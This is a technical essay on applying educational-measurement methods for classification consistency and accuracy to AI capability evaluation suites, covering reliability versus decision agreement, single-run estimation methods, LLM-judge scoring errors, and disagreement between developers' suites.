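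By the early 1970s, some schools had pupils work through short units at their own pace. After each unit, a mastery test decided whether the pupil moved on or got more help. Any number of pupils could pass, and nobody needed to rank them. In their 1972 conference paper, *Toward an Integration of Theory and Method for Criterion-Referenced Tests*, Hambleton and Novick treated the test's task as sorting pupils into two groups and gave two reasons why reliability could not show how well a test did this.

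The first is that reliability is low when true scores hardly differ, however good the test is. Pupils take mastery tests just before or just after a unit, so most score low or most score high. Hambleton and Novick cite an extreme case from Ronald Carver, in which everyone in a group gets similar scores on both versions of a test. The results repeat almost perfectly, but the correlation between the two versions is close to zero.

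Their other reason is that a correlation penalises large errors more than small ones, wherever they occur. In a pass or fail decision, a 30-point error is harmless if the pupil stays on the same side of the cut score, but an error of only two points can send the pupil to the wrong class. They rejected a rival coefficient from Samuel Livingston for much the same reason, since it also measured distance, though from the cut score instead of the average.

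Hambleton and Novick suggested a simpler measure, decision consistency, which is the proportion of pupils who would get the same decision from two parallel tests. In 1974 Hariharan Swaminathan, Hambleton and James Algina proposed using kappa to correct it for chance agreement. By 1980, research that counted only right and wrong decisions had split into work on the consistency of decisions and work on the probability of error. Traub and Rowley reviewed this research in *Reliability of test scores and decisions* (1980) and called for simple ways to estimate the probability of error.

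The failure of reliability also runs the other way, and this is the more worrying direction for AI. Take 20 models with a cut score of 50%. Four have a true score of 10%, twelve have a true score of exactly 50%, and four have a true score of 90%. Measurement error has a standard deviation of 5 points and is as likely to raise a score as to lower it. The variance of the true scores is 640 and the variance of the errors is 25, so

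reliability = 640 / (640 + 25) = 0.96

Almost any examination board would be satisfied with that. But each of the twelve models at the cut score has an even chance of landing on either side, so two parallel versions of the suite will agree on only about six of them on average. They will almost always agree on the other eight. Expected agreement is therefore 14 out of 20, or 70%, and kappa is 0.40.

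If the cut score moves to 30% and nothing else changes, every model is at least 20 points away from it, which is four times the standard deviation of the errors, and agreement rises to nearly 100%. Reliability stays at 0.96 because its formula doesn't include the cut score. A developer that reports a highly reliable suite has therefore shown that the suite's scores can separate weak models from strong ones, but not that another run would give the same verdict on a borderline model.

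Two developers' suites can also correlate highly and still put the same model on different sides of a threshold. If suite B scores every model exactly 20 points lower than suite A, the correlation is perfect. But if both suites use the same threshold, every model that scores less than 20 points above it on suite A will fall below it on suite B.

### Which figure to ask for

| What a regulator wants to know | Measure | How it can mislead |
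|---|---|---|
| Would these models face the same safeguards under another suite? | Raw agreement, with all four counts | Both suites may be wrong together |
| Do the suites match more often than their shares of "above" would produce by chance? | Kappa | It changes with the mix of models |
| How many dangerous models escape stronger safeguards? | False "below" verdicts, as a share of dangerous models | The suite's own true scores may understate the danger |
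| How many models carry safeguards they don't need? | False "above" verdicts, as a share of models below the threshold | The answer depends on how much help counts as dangerous |
| Can the scores rank models or track progress? | Reliability | It ignores the cut score |

The table omits overall accuracy because accuracy weights both kinds of error equally. Hambleton and Novick give an example in which wrongly passing a pupil is eight times as bad as wrongly holding one back. A pupil with an 85% chance of having mastered the unit should then be held back, since the expected loss from passing the pupil is 8 × 0.15 = 1.2 and the expected loss from holding the pupil back is only 0.85. For AI, the worse error is presumably a false "below". Suppose it is eight times as bad as a false "above". On a panel of 20 models, a suite whose only errors are two false "below" verdicts and a suite whose only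 errors are two false "above" verdicts are both 90% accurate, but the first has a total loss of 16 and the second a total loss of 2.

Mellenbergh and van der Linden concluded that a decision procedure should be judged by how close it comes to the best available decisions, rather than by its consistency. They are right in principle, because a regulator cares about agreement partly to make sure dangerous models have safeguards, and consistent mistakes don't help with that. But their approach is harder to apply, since it requires deciding how bad each kind of error is and estimating how often each occurs, while measuring agreement requires only two sets of verdicts.

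Agreement also matters for fairness, even when accuracy is good. In *Estimating Classification Consistency of Screening Measures*, Gonzalez, Georgeson and colleagues imagine someone applying for disability services who falls below the cut-off one day but would have qualified the next. Their hypothetical test is accurate but inconsistent. Because it is accurate, only a minority of applicants can be affected this way, but for them the outcome is arbitrary. A company whose model gets strict safeguards because of the test suite it happened to use would have a similar complaint.

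### What the testing profession expects

Three American professional associations jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The 2014 edition asks anyone who uses a test for classification to estimate the percentage of people who would be classified the same way if the procedure were repeated. It also asks test makers to report the standard error for the whole test and, where possible, near each cut score. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) lists the committee responsible for revising that edition.

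Test makers who report the percentage of people classified the same way twice should also say what they count as a repetition and why, how they calculated the figure, and which group of people it describes. They usually estimate it from a single sitting, but the *Standards* urge them to test people twice where security and the number of test takers allow. This can take few resources. Gonzalez and colleagues cite a study in which 135 people completed questionnaires about alcohol use twice, a week apart, and between 82% and 91% of them fell on the same side of the cut-off both times.

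The *Standards* set no minimum percentage. They leave that to professional judgement and call for more precision when a decision is hard to reverse. By that reasoning, a verdict that allows a company to publish a model's weights needs better evidence than one that allows a limited trial, because the company can end a trial but can't recall the weights.

This requirement would be a useful start for AI developers but would leave two large gaps. It covers consistency rather than accuracy, so a suite that reliably missed dangerous models could satisfy it. It also covers only repetitions of one test, so a developer could truthfully report 95% consistency for its own suite even if a competitor's suite put many of the same models on the other side of the threshold.

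## Estimating consistency from one run of a suite

The most direct way to measure consistency is to give everyone two versions of the test, but examination boards rarely do this because a second sitting is expensive. In *A Practical Comparison of Decision Consistency Estimates*, Wolkowitz and Smith (2024) also point out that nobody can retake an examination under identical conditions without remembering the first attempt. Since the 1970s, specialists in educational measurement have therefore developed ways to estimate, from a single sitting, how often a second version would give the same verdict.

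A tester can restart an AI model from scratch, so it won't remember the first run. A second run is still expensive, because rerunning the same tasks doesn't show how the model would do on fresh ones. To find that out, a developer has to write, check and run new tasks, whereas an estimate from one run costs almost nothing.

All the single-run methods rest on imaginary repetitions of the test, as Brennan and Wan (2004) observe in *A Bootstrap Procedure for Estimating Decision Consistency for Single-Administration Complex Assessments*. The analyst estimates an examinee's true score and works out how far observed scores would scatter around it. That gives the chance *p* that the examinee passes any one version. If the errors on two versions are independent, then

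chance of the same verdict twice = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

An examinee who passes 90% of the time will get the same verdict on two independent sittings 82% of the time, and one who passes half the time will get the same verdict 50% of the time. The test's decision consistency is the average of these rates of agreement over the whole group.

Wan, Brennan and Lee (2007) describe the early methods in *Estimating Classification Consistency for Complex Assessments*. In 1976, Huynh assumed that a group's true scores follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The same year, Subkoviak calculated consistency for each examinee and then averaged the results, making no assumption about the group. In 1990, Hanson and Brennan extended Huynh's method to a beta distribution with four adjustable parameters. All three methods were meant for tests with only right-or-wrong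 questions.

### The Livingston-Lewis method

Livingston and Lewis (1995) removed that restriction in *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Test Scores*. Their method works with essays, partial credit and weighted totals. It requires the distribution of scores, the test's reliability, the lowest and highest possible scores, and the cut score. Lathrop notes that the method appears often in the technical reports of testing programmes.

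The analyst begins by converting the test into an equivalent number of simple questions, its effective test length. This is the number of independent, equally difficult, right-or-wrong questions that would produce scores of the same precision:

effective length = [(*M* − *L*)(*H* − *M*) − *r*·*s*²] / [*s*²(1 − *r*)]

Here *M* is the average score, *s*² the variance of the scores, *r* the reliability, and *L* and *H* the lowest and highest possible scores. One of the American bar examinations that Wan and colleagues studied had 200 multiple-choice questions and ten essays, each marked from 1 to 12. Its scores had an average of 197.3, a standard deviation of 26.3 and a reliability of 0.866, so the formula gives an effective length of about 242.

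The effective length depends on the possible range of scores. If the lowest possible total on that examination were 0 instead of 10, the effective length would be about 255. In an earlier report, *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Composite Scores*, Livingston and Lewis (1993) acknowledge this sensitivity but find that the estimates of consistency and accuracy are not similarly sensitive.

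The remaining steps are easier to follow with numbers. Wolkowitz and Smith invented a ten-question test that 100 people take, with a reliability of 0.60 and a pass mark of 5. The average score is 5.59 and the variance is 5.30, so

effective length = (5.59 × 4.41 − 0.60 × 5.30) / (5.30 × 0.40) ≈ 10

This matches the real number of questions, as it should for a simple test.

The analyst next estimates the distribution of true scores. Observed scores are more spread out than true scores because they include measurement error, so the analyst looks for a beta distribution that would reproduce the observed spread once the error is added. For these 100 people, that distribution has parameters 3.81 and 3.01 and an average of 56%, with most true scores between 20% and 90%. Livingston and Lewis use the four-parameter version, in which the lowest and highest true scores can also vary. This helps with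 multiple-choice tests, where even people who know nothing get some answers right by guessing. The combination of a four-parameter beta distribution with binomial errors goes back to Lord (1964), who found in *True-Score Theory* that it fitted most of the score distributions he tried.

The binomial distribution then gives the chance of passing for each true score. It treats the ten questions like ten tosses of a biased coin.

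| True score | Chance of scoring 5 or more out of 10 | Chance of the same verdict twice |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 94% |
| 40% | 37% | 54% |
| 50% | 62% | 53% |
| 60% | 83% | 72% |
| 80% | 99% | 99% |

Finally, the analyst averages over the beta distribution, giving common true scores more weight than rare ones. For consistency, this produces the following table:

| | Second version: pass | Second version: fail |
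|---|---|---|
| First version: pass | 55% | 13% |
| First version: fail | 13% | 20% |

The two versions agree about 74% of the time, and kappa is about 0.42. (The cells add up to 101% because of rounding.) Wolkowitz and Smith used the four-parameter version and got the same four rounded figures.

For accuracy, the analyst compares each imaginary verdict with the true score instead of with a second verdict:

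| | Verdict: pass | Verdict: fail |
|---|---|---|
| True score at or above 50% | 55% | 8% |
| True score below 50% | 12% | 25% |

About 80% of the verdicts are right. Wrong passes outnumber wrong fails because a score of exactly 5 counts as a pass, so people whose true score is just under 50% pass more often than they fail. The model predicts that 67 or 68 people would pass, but 71 did. Livingston and Lewis include a final adjustment that makes the predicted pass rate match the actual one.

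### Methods that start from the tasks or from estimated ability

The binomial step assumes that an examinee has the same chance of success on every question. Item response theory drops that assumption and estimates the properties of each question separately. In a widely used version,

chance of success = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−1.7*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the examinee's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability, and *c* is the chance of success for someone with very little ability. If *c* is 0.2, an examinee whose ability equals the question's difficulty succeeds 60% of the time.

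Lee uses these item parameters to work out how often an examinee of a given ability would get each possible total. Listing every combination of right and wrong answers would take far too long, since 50 questions have more than a thousand trillion. The Lord-Wingersky recursion avoids this by adding one question at a time:

new chance of total *x* = (old chance of *x*) × (1 − *P*) + (old chance of *x* − 1) × *P*

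where *P* is the chance of success on the question just added. Suppose an AI model has chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 on three tasks:

| Total | After task 1 | After task 2 | After task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.032 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.344 |
| 2 | – | 0.54 | 0.516 |
| 3 | – | – | 0.108 |

If the cut score is 2, the model scores above it with probability 0.516 + 0.108, or 62.4%, and two versions of the suite give it the same verdict about 53% of the time. Lee calls this the conditional index because it applies to one level of ability. The overall index is its average over the abilities in the group. To measure accuracy, Lee averages in the same way the probability that a verdict falls on the same side of the cut score as the examinee's expected score.

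Rudner (2001) offers a shortcut in *Computing the Expected Proportions of Misclassified Examinees*, for tests that report estimated ability instead of a total. He assumes that the estimates follow a normal curve centred on the true ability:

chance of an estimate above the cut = 1 − Φ((cut − *θ*) / standard error)

where Φ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies to the left of a given point. If the true ability is −0.5, the cut is −0.2 and the standard error is 0.39, the examinee lands on the wrong side about 22% of the time. Rudner uses this to calculate accuracy, but the same probability could go into the formula for consistency.

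In Rudner's example, a 50-question test classifies 88.5% of examinees correctly. He puts its reliability at 0.92, although the average standard error he reports implies no more than about 0.87. The test wrongly fails 8.5% of those who should pass and wrongly passes 15.8% of those who should fail. Adding ten questions with difficulty exactly at the cut score raises overall accuracy to 91.7%.

Rudner (2005) extended the method to partial credit and several score bands in *Expected Classification Accuracy*. For a ten-question Maryland reading test with five bands, he estimated an accuracy of 81.4%. Halving the standard errors would raise this to 91%, and quartering them would raise it to 95%. If this were done only by adding similar questions, the test would need about 40 questions in total to reach 91% and about 160 to reach 95%. Rudner also tried a rougher calculation that needs standard errors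 only at the band boundaries and the ends of the scale, and got 78.0%. An outsider could do much the same with a developer's published standard errors if the developer also published its cut scores and the spread of its models' abilities.

However, a normal curve describes the extremes poorly. Under the usual estimation method, a model that solves no tasks has no finite ability estimate, and weak models may well solve none in a hard suite.

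### How the methods compare

Wan and colleagues tested four methods in a simulation. They drew pairs of tests from a pool of 11,000 invented questions, gave them to 1,000 simulated examinees, and treated the average agreement over 1,000 pairs as the true consistency. They then applied each method to single tests and repeated this 100 times. They tried 96 combinations of test length, cut score and correlation between the abilities that two question formats measured.

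The Livingston-Lewis method's average error in estimating agreement was usually below 2 percentage points. A simpler method, which assumes that scores on the two versions follow a joint normal distribution, did about as well. Two methods derived from Subkoviak's, which take one examinee at a time, overestimated agreement when the cut score was near the average score. On one 27-question test, the true agreement was 69.6%, the Livingston-Lewis estimate averaged 70.6%, and the two one-at-a-time estimates averaged 76.8%.

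They were too optimistic because they treated each examinee's observed score as the true score. Observed scores are more spread out, so this puts too many examinees at a safe distance from the cut. Wan and colleagues corrected for it by moving each score towards the group average:

corrected score = group average + √reliability × (observed score − group average)

After this correction, the two estimates for the 27-question test fell to 70.6% and 70.0%.

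A method with a small average error can still give a poor estimate from one test. With a lower cut score on the same short test, the Livingston-Lewis estimates had a standard deviation of nearly 5 points across different sets of questions, even with 1,000 examinees. The method also underestimated kappa when few examinees passed. With a cut at 80% of the marks, true kappa on the short test was 0.28 and the average estimate was 0.18. Even on a test with 210 questions, the estimate was 0.55 when the true value was 0.61. This matters for AI suites with thresholds that only the strongest models reach, because they also have few passes.

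On real examinations, where nobody knows the true value, researchers can only compare the methods with each other. Lee did this with two school tests:

| | Consistency, item response theory | Consistency, Livingston-Lewis | Accuracy, item response theory | Accuracy, Livingston-Lewis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, pass or fail | 88% | 85.5% | 91–92% | 90% |
| Science, four levels | 73–75% | 71% | 81–82% | 79% |

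The ranges cover six versions of the item response model, and the choice of version made little difference. On the science test, one version failed to fit 40 of the 47 questions and another failed to fit only 6, but their estimates of consistency differed by less than half a percentage point.

The two methods give different results mainly because they define a repetition differently. In item response theory, a repetition is a second test whose questions have exactly the same parameters as the first, while in the binomial model it is a new random draw of questions, which may be easier or harder. In the example with three AI tasks, the variance of the total is 0.49 if the chances of success stay at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, but 0.74 if every task has the average chance of 0.57, as the binomial model assumes.

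When a developer wants to know whether its verdict would hold on a new set of tasks, it is usually more realistic to treat the tasks as a random draw, because nobody can write 50 new tasks that each match an old one in difficulty. A developer that switched from Livingston-Lewis to item response theory could report consistency a few points higher without having improved its suite.

Wolkowitz and Smith compared Livingston-Lewis with the normal method and with a simple method that Wolkowitz had proposed in 2021. The simple method puts a 95% interval around each observed score and counts the share of examinees within it who are on the same side of the cut as that score. On simulated scores that followed a normal curve, the three methods never differed by more than 2 percentage points. They differed more on a skewed set of scores from a 31-question test, where the most common score was 30. With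 the cut at 30, the estimates were 82.5% for Livingston-Lewis, 84.4% for the normal method and 74.3% for the simple method. On a real licensing examination with skewed scores, the largest difference was about 6 points.

An AI suite that the newest models have nearly mastered would have scores much like those of the 31-question test. If the cut were also near the top, the choice of method could change the reported consistency by 10 points, and the comparison does not show which figure would be right.

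Wolkowitz and Smith broadly support an older guideline from Subkoviak that tests used for serious decisions should have a consistency above 85%. But they consider this unrealistic for some professional examinations, where many candidates are close to the pass mark. It would also be unrealistic for a suite that a developer uses mostly on models near a threshold.

The reliability estimate used in the Livingston-Lewis method can matter as much as the choice of method. Wan and colleagues converted one set of bar examination scores to a new scale without changing anyone's rank or verdict. Consistency should have stayed the same, but the reliability estimate fell from 0.866 to 0.850 and the Livingston-Lewis result changed with it. Deng (2011) found in *Evaluating IRT- and CTT- based methods of estimating classification consistency and accuracy* that the Livingston-Lewis method systematically underestimated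 consistency when it used Cronbach's alpha, the most common reliability coefficient. The method did noticeably better with a version of alpha that treats the sections of a test separately.

### Whether AI suites meet the assumptions

These estimates all describe consistency with another version of the same suite, not with a rival's suite. They may not even apply to the developer's own next suite if the developer has made the tasks harder because models have become stronger.

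The binomial model also treats the tasks as a random sample from a larger domain, but developers pick tasks to cover the steps of an attack. A suite with ten tasks for each of five stages varies less from version to version than 50 tasks drawn at random, because every version has the same mix of stages. Brennan and Wan's bootstrap builds imaginary suites by drawing repeatedly from the tasks that the AI model attempted, and it can preserve this mix by drawing from each stage separately. It then applies the suite's own scoring rule, however complicated. A developer that judges models by their weakest stage could therefore use it, whereas the Livingston-Lewis method would have to reduce that rule to a single effective test length.

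The bootstrap fails if a stage has only one task, because every resampled suite then contains that same task. A cyber suite built around one long simulated attack has this problem, and no formula can estimate from the model's result on that attack how it would do on a different one.

A more common difficulty is that the tasks are not independent. Suppose a model's true score is 60%, the cut score is 65%, and the suite has 50 tasks. If the tasks are independent, two versions of the suite give this model the same verdict about 64% of the time. If they instead form ten groups of five, and the model solves or fails all the tasks in a group together, the figure is about 53%, barely above the 50% expected from coin tosses. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence will report the higher figure. Treating each group as one large task scored from 0 to 5 would avoid most of the error, but the analyst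 has to know which tasks belong together.

The assumptions about examinees are the hardest to satisfy. Lee had 500 pupils for one test and about 4,000 for the other, while a developer may have only 20 models to test. That is too few to estimate three parameters for every task, or to learn much about the shape of a beta distribution. Many of those models may also be successive versions of one another, so they provide less information than 20 unrelated examinees would. The developer needs to classify its next model, which may be stronger than all of them.

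Consistency can be estimated for one model at a time, without a population of models. If a model solves 33 of 50 tasks and the cut is 30, the binomial model gives it about an 85% chance of landing above the cut on a fresh set of tasks. Two fresh sets would agree about 75% of the time. Brennan and Wan distinguish these two figures. For a developer that already has a verdict, the 85% is more useful because it is the chance that a new set of tasks would give the same verdict.

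This approach proved too optimistic in the simulation, and correcting it again requires a population of comparable models. If those models average 50% and the suite's reliability is 0.64, the correction lowers this model's score from 66% to 62.8% and its chance of landing above the cut from 85% to about 71%. If they averaged 70%, the correction would raise the score slightly instead. Someone must therefore decide which models are comparable, and for a model unlike its predecessors there may be no good answer. It seems more honest to report the uncorrected figure and say that it is probably too high than to choose a comparison group to make it precise.

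### Mistakes in scoring

Even a suite that met all these assumptions could have a bad marker. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that the standard estimates can give very little information about how good the marker is. The paper is about using one AI model, called the judge, to mark another's answers.

Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten claims, and each answer included only some of them. Zhu often replaced a missing claim with a plausible sentence on the same topic. Zhu therefore knew the correct mark for every claim without relying on a human marker.

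The judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It returned a complete set of verdicts for 180 of the answers, and 4.72% of its verdicts on individual claims were wrong. Almost all the errors were in the answers' favor. The judge credited 10.4% of the claims that were absent and missed only 0.1% of those that were present.

Zhu then imagined a rule under which an answer passes if it contains at least a certain number of the ten claims. In this set-up the answers are the examinees and the claims are the tasks. Zhu compared the judge's real accuracy with the Livingston-Lewis estimate, and also calculated that estimate from the correct marks, as if a perfect scorer had produced them:

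| Pass mark | Judge's real accuracy | Livingston-Lewis accuracy, judge | Livingston-Lewis accuracy, perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 88% | 85% |
| 5 | 93% | 81% | 78% |
| 6 | 90% | 76% | 75% |
| 7 | 92% | 75% | 77% |

The method gives even a scorer that never makes a mistake an accuracy of only 75% to 85%, because it treats the ten claims as a sample from all the claims that the checklist might have included. It estimates whether each answer would stay on the same side of the pass mark if the list were much longer. An answer with exactly five of the ten claims might contain 40% or 60% of the longer list. This uncertainty comes from the choice of claims, so more careful marking would not remove it.

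At three of the four pass marks, the judge's estimate is higher than the perfect scorer's, probably because the judge scores generously, adding almost half a claim to the average answer. The average was already between five and six claims, so the extra credit moves many answers further above a pass mark of 4 or 5, which makes their verdicts look less likely to change. At a pass mark of 7, it moves many answers closer to the pass mark, and the judge's estimate falls below the perfect scorer's.

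Checking how well the statistical model fits does not reveal the problem. The beta distribution fitted the judge's totals well, and Zhu calculated a reliability coefficient of 0.522 from the judge's marks and 0.523 from the correct marks. In simulations with the judge's error rate held constant, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the answers varied in quality.

Zhu also examined the dependability index, which readers can easily mistake for an accuracy because it runs from 0 to 1 and takes the pass mark into account:

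dependability = average squared distance of true scores from the pass mark / average squared distance of observed scores from the pass mark

It measures distances instead of counting right and wrong decisions, as did Livingston's coefficient, which Hambleton and Novick rejected in the 1970s. It was between 0.52 and 0.74 for the judge, 0.22 to 0.38 below the judge's real accuracy, and between 0.54 and 0.68 for the perfect scorer.

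The experiment used one judge and artificial answers. The judge's 4.72% error rate is probably lower than it would be on realistic material, because spotting a familiar sentence is easier than judging whether a laboratory protocol would work. If the 30 answers without usable verdicts all count as wrong decisions, the judge's real accuracy at a pass mark of 5 drops from 93% to about 80%. The figures for the perfect scorer don't include the judge's errors, but Zhu calculated them from the same 180 answers, so they depend on how Zhu built the answers and checklists. A longer checklist would raise these figures, because the result would depend less on which claims were chosen.

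A developer that uses an AI judge therefore needs separate evidence about the judge's marking. The best evidence is a set of answers with known correct marks, which shows how often the judge errs and in which direction. Without such answers, Zhu suggests rewording the judge's instructions and measuring how much the marks change. Three wordings would give only a rough estimate of that change, and this method would not detect a judge that is generous under every wording.

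Consistently generous scoring could easily change a verdict about a dangerous capability. If a judge adds 5 points to every score, a model with a true score 3 points below the threshold will tend to score above it on every version of the suite that judge marks. The versions would usually agree on the wrong verdict.

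## The probability that two suites disagree about one model

Estimates from a single run cannot show how often two developers' suites would disagree, because the suites may set their thresholds at different levels and measure somewhat different abilities. A short calculation gives the chance of disagreement, but no one seems to have published the inputs for any pair of AI suites. The numbers below are therefore illustrations, not estimates for real suites.

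### One model

Suppose suite A would put a model above the threshold with probability *a*, and suite B with probability *b*. The suites disagree if A's verdict is "above" and B's is "below", or the other way round. If their errors are independent, the first outcome has probability *a*(1 − *b*) and the reverse has probability *b*(1 − *a*), so

chance of disagreement = *a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*)

Independence here means that, for this model, bad luck with the tasks in one suite doesn't make bad luck in the other more likely.

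We can calculate *a* and *b* from the model's true score, the cut score and the standard error on each suite. A model might have a true score of 60% on suite A, where the cut is 65%, and 48% on suite B, where the cut is 45%. If the standard error is 7 points on both suites and errors are normally distributed, *a* is 24% and *b* is 67%. The chance of disagreement is then 0.24 × 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.76, or about 59%. Cases in which only suite B puts the model above its cut account for 51 of those 59 percentage points.

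| Chance of "above" on suite A | Chance of "above" on suite B | Chance of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 2% |
| 90% | 90% | 18% |
| 90% | 70% | 34% |
| 50% | Any value | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 82% |

If one suite is equally likely to place a model above or below the threshold, it has a 50% chance of disagreeing with any other suite about that model, even one that is always right.

When *a* and *b* both equal *p*, the formula becomes 2*p*(1 − *p*), which Brennan and Wan use for the chance that one examinee gets inconsistent decisions from two versions of the same test. This chance is at most 50%. Two different suites can disagree about a model far more often, and when they do, luck with the tasks can't fully explain the disagreement.

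### Many models

For a group of models, the expected share of disagreements is the average of the individual chances. Developers seldom know *a* and *b* for every model, but under stronger assumptions they need only the correlation *r* between the observed scores on the two suites. Suppose that the scores follow a joint normal distribution across models, and that each cut is at the median, so each suite puts half the models above. Then

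share of models on which the suites disagree = arccos(*r*) / π

where arccos(*r*) is the angle, in radians, whose cosine is *r*.

The proof is geometric. Convert both sets of scores to standard units, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An analyst can then write any such pair of scores as

score on A = *u*

score on B = *r* × *u* + √(1 − *r*²) × *v*

where *u* and *v* are independent and each follows a standard normal curve. Plot every model as a point with coordinates *u* and *v*. The cloud of points is round, so a model is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. Suite A's cut is a straight line through the centre and so is suite B's, and the two lines cross at an angle of arccos(*r*). The suites disagree about the models in the two opposite wedges between the lines. A full turn is 2π, so each wedge holds arccos(*r*) / 2π of the models, which matches the formula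 in MathWorld's *Bivariate Normal Distribution*. Adding the two wedges gives the result.

| Correlation between observed scores | Disagreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5% | 0.91 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 14% | 0.71 |
| 0.81 | 20% | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 33% | 0.33 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 |

Even at a correlation of 0.95, two suites give conflicting verdicts on one model in ten. The correlation would have to reach 0.988 to reduce disagreement to 5%, and 0.9995 to reduce it to 1%.

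For a given correlation, two suites with matching cuts disagree most often when both cuts are at the median. If only the top tenth of models reach the cut on each suite, a correlation of 0.90 produces 6% disagreement instead of 14%. But because each suite puts only 10% of models above the threshold, about 31% of the models that suite A flags as dangerous would still fall below the threshold on suite B.

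Normality is also a strong assumption, which Brennan and Wan call "usually highly implausible" for examinations. It worked well in the simulation of bar examination methods, but that simulation used hundreds of examinees, and the scores of 20 AI models from a few companies might be far from normally distributed. The formula is best used to estimate roughly how large disagreement can be and to see what would reduce it.

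### Three causes of disagreement

Two suites can disagree about a model because chance error pushes its score across the threshold on one suite but not the other. The suites may also measure partly different abilities, so a model may truly be stronger on one than the other. Finally, the thresholds may be set at different levels of ability, in which case the suites would disagree about some models even if they measured the same ability perfectly.

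The correlation *r* reflects chance error and differences in ability, and a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904 separates the two. *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability*, a textbook chapter, gives the derivation. Assume that errors on each suite have nothing to do with true scores or with errors on the other suite. They then add to the spread of the observed scores but not to the covariance, the extent to which scores on the two suites rise and fall together. If ρ is the correlation between true scores, the covariance is

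ρ × (standard deviation of true scores on A) × (standard deviation of true scores on B)

Dividing by the standard deviations of the observed scores turns this into *r*. Since reliability is a ratio of variances, each ratio of standard deviations is the square root of a reliability:

*r* = ρ × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If the true scores correlate at 0.90 and each suite has a reliability of 0.90, then *r* = 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, and the suites disagree on 20% of models. If the suites were perfectly reliable, or if they measured exactly the same ability, *r* would be 0.90 and they would disagree on 14%. Measurement error and the difference in abilities would each produce 14% disagreement on their own, so there is no basis for assigning 14 of the 20 points to one and 6 to the other.

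Anyone who knows the reliabilities can reverse the formula and estimate the true correlation by dividing *r* by the square root of their product. Schumacker writes in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* that analysts can use this to determine whether a low correlation comes from measurement error or from differences between the tests. An observed correlation of 0.81 implies a true correlation of 1 if both reliabilities are 0.81, but only 0.85 if both are 0.95. The developers need more tasks in the first case, but adding tasks would do little good in the second.

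The Spearman-Brown formula gives the effect of making a suite *n* times as long with tasks of the same kind:

new reliability = *n* × old reliability / (1 + (*n* − 1) × old reliability)

The next table applies it to two suites with an initial reliability of 0.90. In the last column, the suites measure the same ability, but their cuts are half a standard deviation of true scores apart, with one a quarter of a standard deviation below the median and the other a quarter above.

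| Length of both suites | Reliability | Same ability, matched cuts | True correlation 0.90, matched cuts | Same ability, misaligned cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 14% | 20% | 21% |
| Twice as long | 0.95 | 10% | 18% | 20% |
| Four times | 0.97 | 7% | 16% | 20% |
| Ten times | 0.99 | 5% | 15% | 20% |
| Endless | 1 | 0% | 14% | 20% |

Adding tasks reduces only chance error, so writing ten times as many lowers disagreement between the misaligned suites by less than 2 percentage points.

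### How much ability do suites share?

General benchmarks, the standard question sets that developers use to compare models, give a rough idea of how closely two suites might correlate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If two capability suites with median cuts were correlated to a similar degree, they would disagree on about 20% of models at a correlation of 0.79 and 25% at 0.68.

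Two suites can disagree about a substantial share of models even if a single general ability explains most of the differences between models, as some researchers report. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one component explains 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. If all pairs of those benchmarks were equally correlated, the correlation would be 0.875, and two benchmarks would disagree about 16% of models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models and ten benchmarks, and its single factor explains 75% of the variance. Two typical benchmarks would then correlate at about 0.75 and disagree about 23% of models.

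Some pairs of suites can correlate much less than the average pair. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a test of writing code, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge. Two suites so weakly related would agree about half the time. However, some correlations in that comparison may rest on as few as five models, and with five models, a result of 0.04 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.87 to 0.89.

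*Safetywashing* (2024) found that biosecurity and chemical security scores on WMDP, a written test of dangerous knowledge, correlated with general capability at about 0.88 and 0.81. (The published figures are negative because the paper gives a model a lower score for knowing more.) Written tests of this kind therefore seem to measure mostly what other benchmarks measure. That may not hold for a suite that tests help with laboratory work, and the correlations are with general capability, not with another test for the same hazard.

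All these correlations are probably too high for the models that matter most, those near a threshold, because those models are usually similar in age and size. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart rank in much the same order on almost any benchmark, so a panel that spans many years produces high correlations. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, finds that the dominant factor in a large collection of benchmark results appears to be largely a stand-in for model size. If a panel has half the spread of true scores and the same measurement error, a reliability of 0.90 drops to 0.69. Two suites that measure the same ability would then disagree on 26% of the panel's models instead of 14%.

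Differences in ability can also be concentrated in one company's models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a single capability number for each model and finds that it predicts benchmark scores well. But it also describes an earlier analysis that found a second component, nicknamed "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. A cyber suite weighted heavily towards coding might put several of Anthropic's models above a threshold, while a suite with more mathematics put them below. Even if suites disagreed about only a small share of models across the industry, most of those disagreements could concern one developer.

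### Misaligned cuts

If two error-free suites measure the same ability, they disagree only about the models between their cuts. With normal scores and cuts a quarter of a standard deviation either side of the median, that share is

Φ(0.25) − Φ(−0.25) = 0.599 − 0.401 = 19.7%

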